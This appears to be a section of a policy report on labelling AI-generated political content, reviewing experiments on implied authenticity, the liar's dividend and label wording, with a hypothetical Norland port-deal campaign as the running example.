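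### Candidates who label their adverts

AI labels on political adverts seem to count against the candidates who use AI. Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024) describes tests of AI disclosures by Scott Brennen's team at New York University, which reported, "We saw AI labels hurt candidates that use generative AI." A candidate can lose support even if the advert persuades people, because viewers may accept its criticism of an opponent and still think less of whoever ran it.

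Whether this penalty is useful depends on which adverts need a label. If a state requires labels only on deceptive depictions of real people, the loss of support may deter deception. California's AB 2355 also covers adverts that are not deceptive, so a candidate who uses AI to draw a harmless picture of a new bridge could lose support too. A foreign campaign could post the same picture unlabelled from a fake account, and no candidate would lose support.

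Such penalties also give honest speakers a reason to stop disclosing. *Drowning in AI Slop* makes this point about lost engagement. A creator paid for views loses income by declaring AI use, and platforms that rely on creators' own declarations may rarely catch those who don't disclose it.

### What a missing label implies

Once some AI content has a label, the absence of a label becomes informative. Suppose that AI made half of the pictures in a feed, and that the platform labels 60% of those and no others. Out of 100 pictures, 30 have a label. Of the remaining 70, AI made 20, so a viewer should think that an unlabelled picture has a 29% chance of being AI-made, down from 50%. In general, if AI made a share *a* of the pictures and the platform labels a share *q* of those, the chance is

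*a*(1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − *aq*).

This inference, called implied authenticity, is correct for the average picture but wrong for one posted by a covert operator. If Norland's operators use fake accounts to post an AI-made photograph of dockers cheering the port deal, they will remove any mark that would trigger a label. The platform may label 60% of AI pictures overall but almost none of Norland's, so viewers who assume the overall rate applies to this photograph will trust it more than they would have before labelling began.

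Viewers can also mistake a genuine picture for proof that its caption is true. A real photograph of cheering dockers in another country needs no AI label, but it is still misleading if the caption places the dockers in Norland.

### Tests of implied authenticity

In research on fact-checks, warnings on some false headlines made unmarked ones seem more accurate. This gave reason to expect that AI labels would make unlabelled content seem more accurate too, but the results for AI labels are mixed.

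| Study | Content | Effect on unlabelled content |
|---|---|---|
| Altay and Gilardi | Headlines | None detected |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | Mostly political images | Seemed slightly more authentic |
| *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* | Political news posts with images | Seemed more authentic |
| *That's another doom I haven't thought about* | News posts with images | More belief in false claims with real photographs |
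| *It Works When It Works* | Political images | Close to zero in total |

In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) showed 877 Instagram users in Germany twelve posts, half with real photographs and half with AI-made or AI-altered images. In the groups with labels, three of the six AI images had one. The study measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly participants believed that the pictured events had happened. Labels lowered this belief by about 0.09 for labelled images and raised it by 0.019 for unlabelled images (95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.031).

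Most of that rise may be harmless. Belief rose by 0.024 for real photographs, as it should if viewers are reasoning well, and by 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the two increases was not significant either, so the experiment does not establish whether viewers became more likely to believe unlabelled AI images.

If unlabelled AI images gained the full 0.019 in belief, labelling would still reduce average belief in AI images as long as platforms labelled more than about one in six of them. This assumes that the gain stays the same whatever share of AI images platforms label, which nobody has shown. Even if average belief fell, a campaign whose images never got a label would see only the increase.

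*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found, in two experiments with 11,044 people in total, that labelling only some content made the unlabelled content seem more authentic. Labels lowered belief in posts even when the posts' claims were true, so honest speakers also lose credibility when they illustrate political news with AI pictures.

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* reports an experiment that paired both true and false claims with either AI images or real photographs. The researchers showed 24 of these news posts to 1,354 people in the US and EU and asked whether they believed each claim. Labels slightly increased how often participants correctly rejected false claims illustrated with AI images, from 82.1% to 84.9%. But participants who saw labels also rejected more true claims illustrated with AI images and believed more false claims illustrated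 with real photographs. Overall, labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, though that result was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.046).

The increase in belief in false claims shown with real photographs matters for foreign influence because most of the incidents in the EEAS count involved no AI tools. A campaign that reuses old war photographs could become more believable when other people's posts carry AI labels. The experiment may overstate this effect, because the researchers asked participants to look for false claims and told those in the label groups that the platform had a labelling system. People scrolling for fun may draw no conclusion from a missing label.

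Altay and Gilardi's null result does not rule out an implied authenticity effect. In their second experiment, labelling some headlines raised ratings of the others by an estimated 0.04 points, with an interval from −0.04 to +0.11. The upper end is as large as the drop in ratings that the label caused for labelled headlines. They also told all participants, including the control group, that any AI headline would be labelled. The control group saw no labels and could conclude that people had written every headline, which would hide an implied authenticity effect. However, they found no significant effect on unlabelled headlines in their first experiment either, and Betzer and colleagues found no spillover from Twitter's state media tags, though few participants noticed those tags.

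*It Works When It Works* offers a possible explanation for the mixed results. Labelling some AI images made later unlabelled images seem more likely to be human-made, but it also made viewers more sceptical in general, and the two effects almost cancelled out. The balance between them could vary with the audience and the number of labels. Pictures may also produce a stronger effect than text because people treat photographs as evidence that something happened.

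### Dismissing genuine recordings

Suppose a real video shows Norland's trade minister offering a bribe, and the minister says AI made it. The benefit a guilty person gets from such a claim is often called the liar's dividend. AI labels could increase this benefit by reminding people how much AI content exists, or reduce it by letting an accuser point out that the platform put no AI label on the video.

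The second argument works only if labels are reliable. By the formula above, a viewer who starts out thinking a video is 50% likely to be AI-made should lower that to 9% on seeing no label if platforms label nine in ten AI videos, but only to 47% if they label one in ten. A viewer who thinks that the minister's enemies would have removed any mark has no reason to lower it at all.

The evidence that people can become too sceptical comes mainly from studies of warnings. Altay and Gilardi cite a 2022 study in which telling people about deepfakes made them more likely to think a video was fake, even when it was real. An "AI-generated" label is a much milder message. Seeing these labels did not reduce trust in news or journalists in Altay and Gilardi's experiments, and Wang and colleagues' notice did not increase concern about misinformation online. In Pawelczyk and colleagues' experiment, real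 photographs seemed more authentic when other images had labels, which is the opposite of what the minister would need.

These experiments lasted minutes, and nobody in them denied a genuine recording. Whether years of labels would help liars or expose them is therefore conjecture. A direct test would show people a feed with or without AI labels, then a real recording, and then show half of each group a denial from the person recorded.

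The evidence on mistaken labels is firmer. Altay and Gilardi found that a mistaken AI label made human-written headlines less credible, and *It Works When It Works* found that labels made people see less human involvement in images, whether or not the images were AI-made. A mistaken label on the bribery video would therefore support the minister's denial. Meta changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI Info" after users complained that it had wrongly flagged their images, according to *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. China requires platforms to label content they merely suspect is AI-made, which could produce more mistaken labels.

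Certifying genuine recordings addresses denial more directly. YouTube shows the notice "Captured with a camera" when a video's signed metadata confirms its origin. But a screenshot removes that metadata, and a whistleblower may delete it to stay anonymous. If viewers came to expect a certificate, the minister could cite its absence as proof of forgery.

### "AI-generated" or "misleading"

A label can describe how content was made or warn that it may deceive. These two kinds of label apply to different posts about the port.

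| Post | "AI-generated" | "Misleading" |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-made picture of the planned port, with an accurate caption | Yes | No |
| An AI-made photograph of dockers cheering the deal | Yes | Yes |
| A real photograph of dockers elsewhere, captioned as Norland | No | Yes |

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, compared the wordings in two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Every image was both AI-made and misleading, like the second post in the table. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, "false" by 0.23 and "manipulated" by 0.27. The difference between "AI-generated" and "false" was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, a label that disclosed the use of AI and warned that the image could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations. Labels that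 mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people said they would share or otherwise engage with the post.

Pawelczyk and colleagues found no difference between the labels "AI-generated" and "misleading", but their "misleading" label also said that the post contained AI media. Adding a warning to an AI disclosure therefore made no detectable difference in their study, which provides little evidence about a warning on its own. Altay and Gilardi tested a label that did not mention AI. The label "false" lowered ratings of false headlines about three times as much as "AI-generated" lowered ratings of AI headlines.

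A warning of harm is therefore better suited to deceptive content. A platform can put one on a misused real photograph and leave the honest picture of the planned port without one. But someone has to check the claim first, which takes time and invites accusations of bias during an election. A platform can add an "AI-generated" label automatically when the file has a machine-readable mark, without judging whether the post is true. That label is useful to people who want to know how a picture was made.
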